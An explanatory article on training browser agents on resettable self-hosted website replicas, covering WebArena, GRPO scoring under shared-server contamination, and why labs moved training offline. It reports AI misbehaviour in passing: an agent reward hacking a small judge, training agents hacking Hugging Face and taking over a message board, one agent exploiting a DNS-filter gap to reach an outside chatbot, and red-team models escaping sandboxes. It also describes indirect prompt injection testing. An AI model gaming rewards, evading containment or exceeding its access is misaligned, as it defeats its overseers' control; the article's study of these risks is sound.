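# Self-hosted copies of web applications for training browser agents with resets

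## What is a self-hosted replica, and how is a browser agent trained on one?

A browser agent is an AI program that operates a web browser for a user. The user gives it a task in plain words, such as buying a certain pair of shoes, and the agent reads the page, clicks, types and moves from page to page until it finishes or gives up. Most run on a large language model. Developers improve the model by having it attempt tasks many times and reinforcing the behavior that led to success, so it needs websites to practice on.

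A replica is a privately hosted, working copy of a web application, or an imitation of a particular website, with its own server and data. The live site is the public website, which its owner controls and real users visit. Whoever hosts a replica can reset it, which means returning it to a chosen earlier state, usually the one in which every attempt begins. *WebHarbor* (2026), a community project with 57 members, offers 153 replicas and 3,518 tasks. About 32% of the tasks require the agent to log in, and about 36% change something that the site stores.

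### One click on "Add to Cart"

In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built a replica of an online shop with about 90,000 products. It runs on Magento, an open-source shop program from Adobe. Every element on its pages has a number, so an agent that has found the right product issues a command to click element 1582, the "Add to Cart" button. A control program passes the click to the browser, and the shop responds as it would to a person's click.

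The browser sends requests to the server, the program that holds the site and answers browsers, using HTTP, the web's protocol. HTTP has several types of request, including GET, which fetches something, and POST, which submits something. Adobe's *Private content*, a page of the shop software's documentation, tells developers to use only POST or the similar PUT for actions that change stored data, such as adding an item to a cart.

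HTTP is stateless, meaning that each request is independent of all the others (CS 161, *Cookies and Session Management*, a university course text). Nothing in a bare request connects it with the customer who logged in two minutes earlier. To make that connection, the server gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests to the same site. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011) set out the internet standard for cookies. The cookie generally doesn't hold the contents of the cart. In an example from Google's *What are cookies?*, an online pet shop's cart cookie holds only an account ID, which the shop uses to look up the cart in its own storage.

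The server uses this identifier to find the session, its record that a particular browser is logged in. Stanford University's *Sessions and Cookies* defines a session more broadly, as data that the server keeps for each active browser, typically in files or a database. Replicas can also use such identifiers to keep agents' data separate. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, does this with a cookie named user_id, so several agents can use one web application at the same time.

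The server can now identify the customer's cart. It updates its database, which stores the shop's products, customers and orders, usually in tables. A new row in one of these tables links the product to the cart. The click has a lasting effect because this row remains in the database after the customer closes the browser.

The customer still has to see the result, and here Magento takes a detour. To save work, the shop computes a page once and sends every visitor the same HTML (the code from which a browser draws a page), as Packt's *Working with private content*, an excerpt from a programming book, explains. A page for everybody can't show one person's cart. So the reply to the click sets a further cookie, which signals that personal content exists. A script in the page then sends a second request, for the personal data alone, and the browser saves the answer in local storage. Local storage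 is a space inside the browser where a site's scripts can keep data from one page view to the next. Unlike cookies, its contents do not travel to the server automatically. The script reads the cart from there, and the counter at the top of the page changes from 0 to 1. (Adobe notes that the software no longer relies on that cookie to decide when the browser's copy is out of date. A configuration file lists the actions that make it so.)

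One click has therefore left new data in two places. The server-side state, which is everything the web server stores, now includes a new database row and perhaps an updated session. The browser-side state now includes a new cookie, a copy of the cart in local storage, and the changed page in memory. The two states can differ. If the shop changes a product's price, the copy in the browser keeps the old price until the customer does something that updates the cart or the copy expires, by default after 60 minutes.

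### The agent's loop

An agent works through a task in a loop: it observes the page, chooses an action and receives the next page. In WebArena, the observation includes the page's address, the open tabs and the content of the current tab, much as a person would see them on the screen. The content can be raw HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a compact outline of the role, text and properties of each relevant element. Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024) add the error message from the last action to the observation in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*. If an agent tries to click a search button that a drop-down menu covers, the next observation contains the error, and the agent can try something else. Most actions are those of a mouse and keyboard, with a few more for tabs and addresses.

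Researchers usually model this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step *t*, the environment is in a state *s*, the agent receives an observation *o* and issues an action *a*, and the website's code determines the next state. "Partially observable" means the observation leaves out some of the state. In the shop, the state includes the new database row, but the agent sees a counter instead of the row.

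Many environments wait for a fixed time or a complete page load before taking the next observation. On modern websites, where scripts replace only part of a page, either rule can produce an outdated view. *WebServ* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead tracks the page's unanswered requests and hands the page to the agent only after none have been pending for, for example, half a second. In the shop, the cart data arrives with the second request, so an agent that looks too early sees an empty cart and may well add the product again.

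### Rollouts, rewards and repeated attempts

A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the start state to the end. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on WebArena's sites. Each rollout ended when the agent issued an exit command or ran out of steps. A program then checked the outcome and assigned a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else. The reward is the number that training tries to raise.

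How to measure success depends on the task. If the task is to place an order, WebArena's check looks for the order itself, and depending on the site it may query the database or read the relevant page. Other rewards give partial credit. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, a simulated store, count how many of the requested attributes and options the purchased product has, add one point if the price is within the limit, and divide by the highest possible total. For sneakers that should be waterproof, soft-soled, black and blue, and under 90 dollars, that total is four, so the right shoe in the wrong color earns 0.75. (A further factor lowers the reward if the agent buys a different type of product altogether.)

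A third option is to let a language model judge. *WebHarbor* did this in training, using GPT-4.1 to assess the agent's final answer. On *WebHarbor*'s 306 test tasks, the trained agent passed 30.0% according to scripted checks and 41.5% according to an AI judge. The judge may have been too generous, or the scripts may have rejected some valid solutions. *WebHarbor* acknowledges that both methods can accept failed attempts and reject valid ones.

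In reinforcement learning, a model learns from such rewards through trial and error. Its policy gives each possible action a probability in each situation. After a batch of rollouts, training makes the actions in the better rollouts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. Wei and colleagues open several browsers on the same starting page, each with its own cookies, and the agent attempts the same task separately in each. Each rollout's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the agent learns nothing from the comparison. The score applies to the whole attempt, so training also reinforces any pointless detours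 in a successful rollout.

Groups in which every attempt fails are a serious problem for an untrained agent. They arise because the reward comes only at the end and one mistake can ruin the whole sequence of actions, as Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*. Trainers therefore often begin with imitation (also called behavior cloning), in which the model learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. Wei and colleagues used 9,460 recorded attempts for this stage and 647 tasks for the reinforcement learning that followed. On 165 other tasks, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model succeeded 8.5% of the time before any of this training, 20.6% after imitation and 44.8% after reinforcement learning. Both sets of tasks came from the same few replicas, so these figures measure progress on those replicas and not performance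 on live sites.

### What a replica contains

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes a replica as three components: the application code, the database state, and a programming interface that lets the trainer inspect that state and verify what the agent did. The agent doesn't need this interface because it works through the browser.

A replica's code can be existing open-source software or a newly written imitation of a site. WebArena's builders installed existing open-source applications and filled them with data from real sites. The *WebHarbor* team had AI coding agents explore particular websites and write imitations of them, which human reviewers then compared with the originals. Nobody can rebuild all of Amazon or YouTube this way, so the team started from a list of tasks and reproduced the pages, records and functions those tasks require. They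 also included enough other content, such as similar products, to keep the right answer from standing out. A replica can therefore handle a purchase correctly but lack large parts of the original site.

Every replica also has a seed state, which is the stored database, files and user accounts as they stand before the agent has done anything. A reset returns the replica to this state. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which extends *WebHarbor*'s replicas, keeps the seed as a read-only database and restores a fresh working copy from it before every rollout. WebArena's users delete the running copy of the site and start a new one from the original image. Both methods clear whatever one rollout changed, such as items left in a shopping cart, before the next begins.

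### Saved pages, working applications and live sites

A replica is easily confused with a saved page, which researchers also use to train and test agents. The simplest kind of saved page is a snapshot that the agent can read but whose "Add to Cart" button does nothing. A more elaborate kind records the traffic between a browser and a real website and plays back the recorded replies later. *MintAct* (2026) uses a collection of these recordings, with changeable details such as timestamps and session IDs removed so that replay works reliably without a network connection. The recorded pages are authentic, but a recording has no cart to update and can only return replies that somebody captured. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites this limit on interaction as a drawback of capture and replay, and reconstructs 244 working websites instead. *MintAct* likewise uses a separate set of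 generated, interactive sites for tasks that change something.

An agent can also be trained on the live site, where the buttons work and the cart belongs to a real shop. *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes training on live websites, with their pop-ups, redirects, layout changes and defenses against automated visitors. Each rollout gets its own isolated browser so that cookies don't carry over from earlier attempts, but the site's owner still controls the database.

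A replica sits between these. It has a database that clicks can change and that the trainer owns. The literature does not always use the terms consistently. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues write that WebArena tests agents on "live websites", although its sites are self-hosted copies whose content changes only when an agent or the host changes it.

### Before and after WebArena

Recordings of real websites came first. For *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write tasks and demonstrate them on real websites, and saved the web traffic to create an offline approximation of each site. They also produced MiniWoB, a set of small tasks, such as ticking the right checkboxes, on pages of 160 by 210 pixels. Liu and colleagues extended it in 2018 with longer tasks and shifting layouts. WebShop (2022), by Yao and colleagues, had 1.18 million real Amazon products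 but only four types of page, and clicking "Buy" only ended the attempt and produced the reward. The best agent succeeded 29% of the time, against 59% for human experts. WebArena (2023) offered full applications with databases behind them. On its 812 tasks, the best agent, which used GPT-4, succeeded 14.41% of the time, against 78.24% for people.

Those scores are now out of date. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the scripted checks on 86.7% of *WebHarbor*'s test tasks using only the browser interface. The *WebHarbor* team thinks its test is almost too easy to be useful for the strongest models, and that its replicas will remain useful mainly for training smaller ones. Its example is a model with about 4 billion parameters that was trained on 2,288 tasks across 123 of the sites.

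## Why train on private copies instead of live websites?

Trainers have good reasons to prefer replicas to live websites. Live sites change and block automated visitors, which spoils experiments, and an agent in training can take irreversible actions on them. By late 2026, some AI companies also wanted to keep their most capable agents off the open internet during development. But replicas take a lot of work. The *WebHarbor* community spent about five months building its 153 sites, and human reviewers went over each site two or three times, for one to two hours a round. Live websites are already built, and their pages are the ones the agent's future users will visit.

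### WebArena's reasons, and what its builders made

Zhou and colleagues built WebArena to compare agents, not to train them, and they hosted the sites themselves to make the comparison fair. Many live sites show visitors a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, and an agent that can't get past it never starts the task. The content and configuration of live sites also change unpredictably. Suppose two teams test their agents on finding the best-rated ergonomic chair in a shop, one in March and the other in September. If the shop drops the chair or redesigns its search page in between, nobody can tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the agents.

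Earlier test environments had avoided this problem, but they were either much simpler than real websites or limited to pages saved in advance. Zhou and colleagues wanted stable sites that still worked like real ones. To decide which sites to build, they sorted about 200 examples from their own browser histories by type. Four types stood out: online shops, discussion forums, sites for developing software together, and content management systems, which people use to create and edit what a website shows.

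They built one site of each type. The shop is the Magento installation with about 90,000 products. The forum runs on Postmill, an open-source program similar to Reddit, and has 127,390 posts. The site for storing and discussing code is a copy of GitLab with 300 repositories, each containing a project's files and their history. These include popular projects with many open issues and small personal ones. The content management system is the administration panel used by an online store's staff. They also added a map, a copy of the English Wikipedia, some user manuals, a calculator and a scratchpad.

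Some tasks use several of the sites. In one, the agent plans a route around Pittsburgh's art museums. It finds the museums on Wikipedia, locates them on the map, and writes the route into a file in the right GitLab repository, where the checking program looks for it.

The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, with an average of 3.3 versions of each. Some ask for information, such as the last time the user bought shampoo. Others ask the agent to reach a certain page or to change something, such as deleting all the reviews by a particular scammer. The shampoo question only makes sense for a customer with a purchase history, so the builders gave each site its own user profiles. On a live shop, that question would require a real customer's account, and researchers could not ask an agent to delete reviews from somebody else's store.

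### Actions that nobody can undo

These last two examples matter even more in training than in testing, because training involves far more attempts by an agent that is less competent, at least at first. *OpenWebRL*, which trained an agent on live websites, collected about 54,000 rollouts. If one in a hundred had ended in an unwanted order, real shops would have received about 540 of them. Closing the browser would not have undone those orders, or any public posts the agent had made.

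Microsoft used both live sites and replicas in developing Fara-1.5, a family of three browser agents that learn by imitation (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, *Fara-1.5*, 2026). A stronger model, GPT-5.4, attempts many tasks. Automatic checks discard the failed attempts, and the smaller models learn to reproduce the rest.

In this process, another program simulates the user. It answers the agent's questions and sometimes adds a further request at the end. This is risky on a live site because if the agent asks whether to complete a purchase and the simulated user agrees, the shop receives a real order. Awadallah and colleagues mention that this would create legal exposure and change other people's data.

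They therefore put a language model between the agent and the simulated user. Before the simulated user can reply, this model compares the agent's question with a list of forbidden actions:

- registering an account
- logging in to a real account
- completing a real checkout
- sending real messages
- posting in public
- changing a subscription
- altering real data
- giving out personal information that identifies someone
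- taking the final steps of a booking

If the question concerns anything on the list, the rollout stops and the developers discard it. The simulated user may answer only harmless questions, such as how to sort the results or which color to pick. The developers log each decision and the reasoning behind it so they can check later whether the list is too strict or too loose. GPT-5.4 is separately instructed not to do anything dangerous or irreversible on live sites.

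The list of banned actions protects the sites, but it also excludes much of what users want an agent to do. Training under these rules includes no successful logins, confirmed purchases or sent messages. The earlier version of the system produced checked rollouts on live sites for about a dollar per task, so cost was not the obstacle.

Because of this restriction, Fara-7B, the predecessor of Fara-1.5, learned never to go past a critical point, which is a step where the agent should stop and consult the user, typically before an action that cannot be undone. Fara-1.5 is supposed to ask for permission and then finish the job if the user agrees. To learn to finish the job, it needs a place where it can take these actions without real consequences. The developers built six replicas for this purpose, covering email, calendars, media streaming, the management of machine learning experiments, marketplaces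 and scheduling. The email site contains the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, with recurring colleagues and calendar invitations that fit the project discussions. An agent can send any number of messages from this inbox, because they never leave the replica and the developers reset the database after each rollout.

### Logging in and checking the result

Many ordinary tasks begin with a login. Awadallah and colleagues consider it dangerous to let an agent attempt these tasks unsupervised, particularly one that is poorly trained and has no safeguards yet. An agent logged in to a real account can spend the owner's money, read their messages or change their password. On a replica, the account belongs to an invented person and its password doesn't work anywhere else.

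Trainers also can't see a live site's database, so they have to judge success without it. On their replicas, the Fara developers save the database before and after each task that changes something, and a program lists every row that differs. A language model then checks that the agent made the changes the task required and no others. An agent that sends the right email but also deletes a conversation fails, even if the final screen looks perfect. On live sites, a group of language-model judges instead writes a scoring guide for each task and grades the rollout step by step, and the developers keep rollouts that score at least 0.8.

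Judges of this kind can work, but the choice of judge matters a lot. *OpenWebRL* used GPT-4.1 as its standard judge, giving it the task, the agent's final answer, a list of the agent's actions and three recent screenshots. When the researchers used a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the agent's training rewards rose while its actual success rate fell. The agent had learned to satisfy the judge instead of doing the tasks, which is known as reward hacking. Another small judge, which the researchers trained on 12,500 rollouts labeled with GPT-4.1's verdicts, did about as well as GPT-4.1. So a trainer can do without the database, but has to trust the judge heavily. Scripts that read a database also make mistakes, but an agent can't add an order to the database just by claiming to have placed one.

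### How often live sites fail

*WebHarbor* reports that live websites disrupted its experiments with two sets of test tasks. Bot detection, software that sites use to recognize and refuse automated visitors, blocked about 38% of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web, which cover 136 popular sites. WebVoyager, from 2024, has 643 tasks on 15 sites, and about 22% of the tasks were out of date because the websites had changed.

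These figures come from people arguing for replicas, and the 38% in particular depends on the browser, the network and the day, which all affect how often a site blocks an agent. *OpenWebRL* obtained its official scores through a paid browser service that reduces blocking. Because other researchers may not have access to such a service, it also reports a success rate that excludes tasks that failed because of blocked pages or broken connections.

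Even so, there is little doubt about the general problem, because researchers who favor live sites run into it too. *OpenWebRL* analyzes 100 rollouts in which the trained agent failed. Problems with access or the environment account for 51% of these failures, poor reasoning or losing track of the user's conditions for 27%, misreading the page or clicking in the wrong place for 13%, and faulty tasks or judgments for 9%. These are shares of the failures, whereas the *WebHarbor* team's 38% is a share of all tasks. The agent failed about a third of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, so if the 100 rollouts are typical, problems with access and the environment caused it to fail roughly a sixth of all the tasks.

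Outdated tasks are easier to deal with, but they need regular maintenance. Microsoft's Fara researchers removed the WebVoyager tasks that had become impossible and updated others, which left 595 of the original 643. Anyone who trains on live sites has to do the same for a much larger collection of tasks. Many tasks, such as finding a hotel room for certain dates in December, expire even if the website doesn't change.

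### The case for training on live sites

Some researchers still train on live websites and get good results. Human demonstrations are expensive, and a fixed collection of them covers only a small part of a varied and changing web. Replicas are limited too, since even 153 sites are a tiny sample and their developers decided in advance what each would contain. On live sites, an agent meets the pop-ups, redirects and slow pages that it will have to deal with later. *OpenWebRL*, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Microsoft, argues that earlier work on reinforcement learning had largely avoided these difficulties by using text-only agents on simulated or self-hosted sites. Its own agent, which works from screenshots and has only about 4 billion parameters, reached 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web.

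The team started with 292,000 tasks on real websites. It removed tasks on obscure or unstable sites, tasks that overlapped with its tests, and near-duplicates, then used about 2,200 of the rest for reinforcement learning. This filtering already sacrifices some of the web's variety for stability.

Each rollout runs in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with its own browser and its own copy of the program that controls the browser. Between 80 and 100 sandboxes run at the same time. If a browser crashes, runs out of memory or keeps an old cookie, it doesn't affect the other rollouts. Because live pages often fail to load on the first try, the software retries the opening page several times. It also sets separate time limits for starting up, performing an action and taking a screenshot, and it ends any rollout after ten minutes.

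The software also records whether each rollout ended because the agent finished, ran out of steps, or produced a command the browser couldn't interpret, or because the page never opened or the sandbox crashed. This lets the trainer exclude rollouts that failed because of the infrastructure rather than the agent. Websites that repeatedly can't be reached can be blacklisted from future training. The team also discards every group of attempts at a task in which all the attempts receive the same reward. This removes tasks that are too easy or too hard for the agent, as well as groups in which the website turned every attempt away.

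A live website can distort training when it blocks only some of the agent's attempts at a task. The site may return a normal-looking page with a refusal on it, so the browser reports that the page loaded correctly. The agent reads the refusal and gives up, and the judge records a failure. *OpenWebRL* samples five attempts per task. If all five would have succeeded but the site refuses two, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. After normalization, the three successful attempts score about +0.82 and the two refused ones about −1.22. Training then discourages whatever the agent did in the refused attempts, even though the agent did nothing wrong.

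The agent seems to spend a good part of its training on CAPTCHAs, refused access and similar barriers. The team searched its written reasoning for phrases about them and found them in 14.2% of steps at the start of reinforcement learning and 23.7% later on. Dealing with these barriers isn't practice at shopping or booking, though it could be an advantage of live training, because an agent on the real web has to recognize when a site has shut it out. The keyword search doesn't show whether the additional reasoning helped.

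### What a fresh browser leaves in place

Starting a rollout with a clean browser doesn't reset the website's server, so anything an earlier rollout saved there remains. If one agent posts a review or reserves the last table in a restaurant, the next agent finds the review online and the table gone. The website's owner and other users also change the site between rollouts, so prices or stock may differ between two rollouts of the same task.

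This hardly matters for many tasks. An agent that looks for a camera under $500 and reports what it found changes little on the site, and *OpenWebRL*'s agent ends every successful task by submitting an answer of this sort. *OpenWebRL* tests the agent on three sets of tasks that consist largely of searching, comparing and navigating. *WebHarbor* points out that tests on live websites rarely include anything behind a login.

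Live sites and replicas suit different tasks, so a trainer can use both. The Fara developers use live sites for tasks an agent can do safely and without an account, and replicas for tasks that involve logins, lasting changes or irreversible actions.

### Waiting and paying for the live web

Speed is another argument for private copies. The best measurements come from a neighboring field, research agents that answer questions by querying a search engine and reading the results. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained one version of such an agent with live web search and another with search over a local collection of documents. Live search cost $4,548 in fees, compared with $17.52 for local search. The agent waited 186 seconds per rollout for live search results and 0.8 seconds for local ones. Search providers also limit how many queries a customer may send, so beyond a certain point,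 adding computers did not speed up the live training.

The ratios don't apply to browser agents, because a browser agent mostly loads pages, which is usually free, and a replica of a whole shop needs more computing power than a search index does. But live sites similarly limit how fast training can run. *OpenWebRL* lets its agent issue several commands at once, such as clicking on a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter, partly because each exchange between the model and a live page takes a long time.

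### The labs move off the live web

All of these arguments are mainly about why the live web is a poor place to train. In the fall of 2026, the danger that agents pose to the web became another reason to train on private copies. On October 23, OpenAI announced stronger containment for training and evaluating its most advanced models in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Built a Giant Fake Internet for Its Agents* that the company now considers it "the responsible approach" to train such models without internet access.

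OpenAI decided to cut off internet access for frontier model training after a series of incidents, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). The best known is the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In another, agents looking for a way to communicate with one another took over a German message board. *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外* (林, 2026) describes a third incident, which is closer to ordinary browsing. On September 20, an agent assigned to find information about a person discovered a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to question an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm and staff began investigating, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended the work with its strongest models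 and resumed it on October 1.

OpenAI's agents now use what the company calls an "offline world" instead of the live web. They practice searching, browsing and working with web applications on web content that OpenAI has indexed and stored in advance. This content is more like saved pages than replicas, although practicing with a web application requires a server that responds.

OpenAI does all reinforcement learning for its frontier models in offline environments, 林 reports. Most of its evaluations, but not all, also bar access to the live web. These restrictions apply to OpenAI's internal research, not to the products its customers use.

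The separation isn't complete either. OpenAI still needs outside connections to run and monitor its experiments. It also had some of its strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra Cyber, look for ways out, and gave them the source code and settings of the system they were attacking. The models escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet, and engineers then fixed the weaknesses. A private copy of the web therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent stays inside it. Pearl adds that isolation has a drawback, since the models now train in surroundings very unlike those in which they will eventually work.

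Pearl also mentions a comparable step that Anthropic had taken before OpenAI. Anthropic cut back live internet access for its internal evaluations, so its decision concerns testing rather than training.

Google followed in November with "Mirror Dimension", a simulated internet for the agents in its Chrome browser. It lets Google test them without touching real sites, according to Webrazzi's *Google'dan yapay zeka ajanları için simüle edilmiş internet ortamı* (2026), and one aim is to see how well they resist indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, hoping that a visiting agent will follow them instead of its user's. On a private copy, a tester can plant such instructions in a product review and see whether the agent obeys, without exposing anyone else to them. Webrazzi presents Mirror Dimension as a testing tool, while Europa Press' *Google crea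 un internet aislado y realista* (2026) says it is for both testing and training.

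## Why must every attempt begin from the same server state?

An agent can change a replica in ways that spoil it for the next attempt. Suppose the task is to create a repository named "travel-notes" on WebArena's copy of GitLab. GitLab doesn't let one account use the same name twice, so after one agent succeeds, the next gets an error even if it fills in the form perfectly. Deleting a scammer's reviews also works only once, because the reviews are then gone. And if one agent places an order, the right answer changes for another agent asked how much the customer has spent.

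Opening a new browser doesn't reset the repository, the reviews or the order, because they are stored in the server's database. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues give a milder example, in which one agent changes the user's bio and the next agent finds the changed text. This contamination is hard to notice because the server still returns ordinary pages and gives neither the agent nor the trainer any warning.

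### Tasks that read and tasks that write

In many tasks, the agent only looks something up or navigates to a page, which leaves the server's data unchanged. Others are writing tasks, in which the agent creates, changes or deletes something. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a family of computer-use agents, counts 374 writing tasks (46%) among the 812 in WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena.

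Whether agents need separate servers depends on the site. Lu and colleagues tested their system on the shop, its administration panel and GitLab, where agents change data. They left out the map and Wikipedia, where agents only look up information, such as driving times, so separate servers would make no difference.

Tasks that only read data also need the reset if other tasks on the site write data. Answering the question about the customer's spending changes nothing, but the expected answer is only correct if nobody else has ordered anything. An agent can also change data during a task labeled as reading, because the label only describes what the task asks for. An agent asked to find an old order may click "Reorder" by mistake, and a poorly trained agent makes more of these mistakes.

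During testing, one way to keep tasks from interfering with each other is to run them in a careful order. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues provide a dependency graph for WebArena that lists which tasks must wait for others, and their software resets the server before testing the next agent. This makes testing slow. Their software can run up to 20 tasks at once on a laptop and 50 to 100 on a large machine, but the dependencies limit it to between two and four for WebArena.

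In training, the agent attempts the same task many times, and these attempts can conflict with each other however the tasks are ordered. *AMBER* (2026), a method for training web agents on long tasks, gives each attempt, or rollout, its own browser session and its own container holding the website. For agents that edit spreadsheets, *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) gives each rollout a separate folder. If rollouts shared a file, one could overwrite another's unfinished work, pass information to it, or damage the final file that the trainer uses to compute the reward.

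### What a taken name does to the scores

WebAgent-R1, the system by Wei and colleagues, scores each rollout against other attempts at the same task. The general method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For a group of attempts with rewards *r*, the score of attempt *i*, called its advantage, is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

where std is the standard deviation.

Suppose four agents try to create "travel-notes", one after another. The first and third do it correctly, and the second and fourth make a mistake and create nothing. The table shows what happens when each attempt gets a clean server, and when all four share one server under two different checks.

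| Server and check | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Clean server for each attempt | 1, 0, 1, 0 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |
| Shared server; the attempt must create the repository itself | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Shared server; the repository only has to exist | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the second row, GitLab rejects the third agent's request because the first agent has taken the name. The third agent did nothing wrong, but it gets the same negative score as the two that failed. In Wei and colleagues' version, this score applies to every token (a word or part of a word) the agent wrote during the attempt. Training therefore discourages opening the right form, typing the right name and clicking the right button. Limiting the size of each update weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it.

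The first agent's success offsets some of this. If it took exactly the same steps as the third, those steps receive +1.73 and −0.58, or +1.15 in total, compared with +2 on clean servers. Training still reinforces them, but more weakly. The shortfall grows as the agent improves. Lu and colleagues use groups of twelve. If ten of the twelve attempts are correct, the correct ones receive about +4.5 in total on clean servers but only +0.6 on a shared server that accepts the name once. If the third agent found a better route than the first, training discourages the better route.

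In the third row, the check only tests whether the repository exists, so the second and fourth agents pass because the first one created it. All the rewards are equal, so the agent learns nothing from the group. The result is worse if the second and fourth agents are the competent ones, because the rewards are then 0, 1, 1, 1. The third agent created nothing, yet it gets an advantage of +0.58, so training reinforces its mistake.

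The damage also lasts beyond the group. If nobody resets the server before the task comes up again, the name is already taken, so all four attempts fail under the stricter check and the task looks too hard. Lu and colleagues and *OpenWebRL* both discard groups in which all rewards are equal. This is sensible on clean servers, but on a contaminated one it would remove the task from training without anyone noticing.

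Trainers can sometimes exclude attempts that failed through no fault of the agent. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes training on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that agents operate by writing code. Rewards are only 0 or 1, so scoring a server crash as 0 would make it look the same as a real failure. The researchers therefore drop crashed attempts, though this can also remove real failures, because the agent's own code can crash the server. They didn't record how many attempts they dropped or test how much dropping them affected the result. A failure caused by a name that is already taken is harder to filter out than a crash, because the server hasn't malfunctioned.

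Real users' accounts contain old repositories, which is a reason to train agents to deal with taken names. The trainer can do this by putting a repository with the taken name in the seed state. Every attempt then faces the same obstacle, and the trainer can write a check that rewards a sensible response to it.

### Did WebAgent-R1 share a server?

Lu and colleagues criticize WebAgent-R1 for letting several agents use one web server, which they write "can lead to interference and unstable training". Their own system, WebServ, gives each agent a separate server.

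Wei and colleagues' account fits the criticism but doesn't confirm it. They give each attempt its own browser but don't mention separate copies of the server or server resets between attempts. They may have reset the server without reporting it.

An example in their introduction suggests that they expected some changes to carry over between tasks. An agent has to log out of an account in one task and edit that account's profile in a later one. They present this as a reason to train on the agent's current behavior instead of old recordings, because the agent can then learn to log back in. This works for changes the agent can reverse, such as a logout, but not for a deleted review.

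Lu and colleagues don't measure the harm. Their ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes, vary the visual information the agent receives but never compare shared servers with separate ones. They report that their trained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 57.3% on the three sites, against 51.8% for WebAgent-R1's 8-billion-parameter model. But the two projects started from different models, and Lu and colleagues first trained theirs to imitate Claude 4.5 Sonnet. After that stage it already scored 54.1%, so it was ahead before reinforcement learning on separate servers began.

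WebAgent-R1's results show no clear sign of severe damage either. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of its smaller, 3-billion-parameter model from 16.7% to 53.3% on GitLab, from 22.9% to 48.6% on the administration panel, and from 11.1% to 24.4% in the shop, all sites where agents write. On the map, where they only read, the rate stayed at 26.9%. If interference had ruined the training, one would expect larger gains on the map than on the sites where agents write. The rate did fall from 42.1% to 26.3% on the forum, where agents also write, but each site has at most a few dozen test tasks, so chance could explain the drop. The gains on the other sites might also have been larger on clean servers.

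A little more evidence comes from a study that tested an agent rather than training one. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) repaired VisualWebArena, a relative of WebArena whose tasks involve images. They warn that the original software prevented proper resets and risked "state leakage across tasks". After their repairs, the same agent's success rate rose from 41% to 47%. But they also made drop-down menus clickable, improved how the software waits for pages to load and fixed other faults, so it's unclear how much the resets contributed.

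The closest measurement of how shared state harms training comes from robotics. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) trained simulated robots to retreat when the ground collapses. When several simulations shared one piece of ground, a collapse in one changed the ground for the others. When each simulation had its own ground, the trained robot succeeded about 70% of the time in a simulated test. With two simulations per piece of ground, interference affected about 28% of the relevant training episodes and success fell to about 50%. With eight, it affected about 73% and success fell to about 45%. With 32 or more, it affected almost all of them and success fell to about 35%.

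These numbers don't apply to websites, where interference depends on how many tasks write data and whether their changes conflict. But they show that sharing can greatly harm training, and that most of the harm may come from adding the first additional user.

No one seems to have measured how much sharing a server affects the training of browser agents. Doing so would take two training runs with the same model, tasks and number of attempts, one on a shared server and one on separate servers. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) compares two training runs with the same data, reward and training settings, but mainly to test whether environments can share the underlying running software to save resources without making the agent worse. The case against shared servers in web training therefore rests on argument, though the argument is strong for tasks that change data on the server.

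### Checking the outcome needs a known start

Contamination can also make a correct check produce the wrong result. Wei and colleagues list three kinds of check in WebArena. One compares the agent's answer with an expected text, another compares the final page's address with an expected one, and the third runs a script that inspects the final state of a page. All three depend on a particular starting state. If someone has placed a new order, the stored answer to a question about total spending is wrong, and an agent that correctly adds up the orders is marked as failing.

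The database comparison that Awadallah and colleagues use for Fara-1.5 depends even more directly on the starting state. If the task was to send an email, the list of changed rows should contain the new message and perhaps routine changes, such as an updated timestamp. The developers use the language model's judgment of this list to select examples for imitation, but a trainer could also turn that judgment into a reward of 1 or 0.

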